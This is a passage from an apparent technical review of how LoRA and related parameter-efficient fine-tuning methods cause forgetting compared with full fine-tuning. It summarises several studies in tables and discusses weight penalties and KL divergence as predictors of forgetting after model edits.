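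When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, LoRA's accuracy on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, fell by 36 to 37 points. A model that switched from always giving the more common MRPC label to always giving the other would lose about 37 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a successful LoRA update forgets, and it doesn't refute the opposite result on six tasks in RoBERTa.

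Pandey also froze different parts of the network:

| Weights trained | Number | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 14.8 million | 14.8 |
| Last layer | 7.7 million | 13.2 |
| Last layer without its attention module | 5.3 million | 5.2 |
| Classifier only | 592,000 | 3.1 |
| LoRA in all layers | 296,000 | 2.6 |
| LoRA in the last layer | 26,000 | 2.9 |

Training only the classifier caused nearly as little forgetting as LoRA did, without LoRA's rank limit. Pandey concludes that freezing the rest of the network explains the result better than low rank does. Parameter count tracks forgetting in the upper half of the table but not in the lower half, where a 23-fold difference in count hardly changes forgetting. The table doesn't give accuracy on the new tasks, so weak learning could explain the low forgetting here too.

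Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, found LoRA worse on both counts. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on texts that other language models had written from 178 official Brazilian clinical guidelines. They then tested it on open questions about the guidelines and on five other tests, including medical questions, university admission questions and instruction following. They call these five tests out-of-distribution, but the tests cover other subjects and skills rather than using shifted versions of the same questions.

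| Training texts | Method | Guideline questions (%) | Other tests (%) | Loss on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.9 | 68.8 | – |
| From one model | Full fine-tuning | 66.3 | 66.9 | 1.9 |
| From one model | LoRA | 65.2 | 62.8 | 6.0 |
| From four models | Full fine-tuning | 86.3 | 64.1 | 4.7 |
| From four models | LoRA | 77.1 | 61.1 | 7.7 |

With texts from one model, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned almost the same amount, but LoRA lost three times as much. The largest difference was in following instructions, where LoRA lost 11.1 points and full fine-tuning lost 3.9. With texts from four models, LoRA learned nine points less and still lost more. LoRA would therefore probably still lose more here if the two methods were matched more closely on how much they learned.

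Abonizio and colleagues suggest intruder dimensions as the cause. The paper doesn't give LoRA's rank or learning rate for this comparison, so an unsuitable learning rate could also be the cause. Either way, the result shows that training fewer weights doesn't always reduce forgetting.

Learning rates have distorted other comparisons. He and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments on LoRA and its variants and found that the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts. Full fine-tuning scored two to three points higher than LoRA at conventional learning rates. This lead disappeared in the model for which they tuned both methods' learning rates by the same search.

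Equal success on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee equal success under distribution shift, either. All the models trained by Alderete and colleagues beat a prompted model with eight billion parameters on ordinary test prompts, but trailed it by 8 to 23 points on adversarial ones. Anyone comparing editing methods should therefore match them on ordinary edit success first, then report accuracy on shifted examples separately.

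### Equal parameter counts, unequal forgetting

If parameter count determined how much a model forgets, methods with equal counts should cause about the same amount of forgetting. Li, Lu and Liu compared six methods with roughly matched counts in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (October 2026). They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and ran three seeds. Four of the methods belong to the LoRA family, and the other two multiply the weights by rotations or reflections instead of adding to them. The researchers measured forgetting in language models as the increase in loss on general text, and in an image generator as the change in its pictures of unrelated subjects.

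LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of the 12 settings: four of six in mathematics, both in coding and three of four in image generation. The study did not test full fine-tuning, so its results favor LoRA only over closely related methods.

Three of the methods differ mainly in where the low-rank factors start. Ordinary LoRA starts from a zero update. PiSSA starts from the strongest singular directions of the original matrix and MiLoRA from the weakest, and both freeze what remains of the matrix. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on code:

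| Method | First coding test (%) | Second coding test (%) | Increase in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8 | 54.1 | 0.023 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

PiSSA caused four times as much forgetting as LoRA. It produced more learning on the first test but slightly less on the second, so a stronger edit probably doesn't explain the whole difference. PiSSA also caused the most forgetting in every complete language comparison at the same learning rate and size. However, LoRA caused the most forgetting in the smallest mathematics setting for Qwen2.5-7B, where tuning for accuracy selected a high learning rate.

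Li and colleagues then restored one group of singular directions at a time to its original state. For all six methods, restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting most. These directions are therefore a likely source of the damage, but they can also contain the new skill. With LoRA, restoring them lowered mathematics accuracy by only one point in Qwen but by 27 points in Llama. Preventing changes to the strongest directions could therefore make an edit fail.

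*Least but not Last* (2026) also suggests that forgetting depends on the choice of directions. It varied where in the list of singular directions an adapter starts. On one dataset, starting at the strongest direction gave a forgetting score of 4.55, while starting much further down gave 2.09, with nearly the same accuracy on the new task (93.3% and 93.7%). Ordinary LoRA had a forgetting score of 6.62 and full fine-tuning 5.30. On another dataset, the model forgot much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (0.43 against 2.69) and learned more.

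The two studies got opposite results for MiLoRA, which caused less forgetting than LoRA on the first of these datasets but more in Li and colleagues' coding tests. Updating the weakest singular directions is therefore not always safe. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts along a direction, but not how often the inputs use that direction or how much the model's answers depend on it.

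Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, measure that dependence more directly. Before training, they compute the gradient of the model's log-probabilities on text that stands in for its earlier training data. The simplest version of their method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty to the loss for each LoRA weight θᵢ:

λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Fᵢ is the squared gradient for that weight, summed over batches of the text, θᵢ⁰ is the weight's starting value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty strongly discourages changes to weights that matter most to the earlier abilities and barely restricts the others. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, this gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than several methods that ignore these gradients. Rank and parameter count were no lower than in ordinary LoRA, so the gain must come from which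 changes the penalty discouraged and how strongly. The method worked with very little substitute text, but the penalty, like C in rewriting, can protect only the abilities that the text exercises.

### Change in outputs as a predictor

All these explanations start from the weights. One can instead measure how much the model's answers change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

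KL = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · log(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x))

π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It becomes large when the new model makes an answer very unlikely that the old one favoured.

They tested it on a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and for a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. Many different sets of answers were fully correct, and some were much closer than others to what the network already did. They trained networks in several ways and measured how much accuracy on clothing each one lost. The table shows how much of the variation in lost accuracy each kind of change explains, using a quadratic fit.

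| Change measured | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities, KL divergence as above | 0.96 |
| Output probabilities, KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Weights, largest singular value of the change | 0.58 |
| Internal activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

The update's largest singular value explained robustness moderately well, which is reasonable since it only sets an upper limit on the change in a layer's output. Every update had full rank, so rank explained nothing, and the experiment can't show whether limiting it would have helped.

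There is some evidence on whether changing fewer weights reduces forgetting. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, caused less forgetting than supervised training on given answers, and earlier work had noticed that it changed fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the smaller number of changed weights to rounding, because the usual 16-bit number format was too coarse to record very small changes. With 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, but performance was identical. The small number of changed weights was thus a by-product of small changes and did not protect the model.

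They also calculated the set of correct answers with the smallest divergence from the original network and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The choice of target answers reduced forgetting without any limit on rank or parameter count.

The link was weaker in language models. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also compared the two kinds of training and found a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. A straight-line fit would therefore explain 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. The study estimated the divergence from only 100 examples per case, which may have weakened the correlation.

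This measure is also harder to apply to model edits, because an edit usually prescribes one answer and the editor can't choose among many correct ones. Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and an edit changes these to 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence on that prompt is about 3.8 for every edit that reaches the same probabilities, whether or not it damages the rest of the model. For equally successful edits, the useful measurement is how much each one changes the model's outputs on other inputs, which should include shifted inputs when assessing robustness. Yuan and colleagues' function-space regularisation already penalises such changes on distorted pictures during fine-tuning, and an editor could compute the same quantity after any edit without labels.
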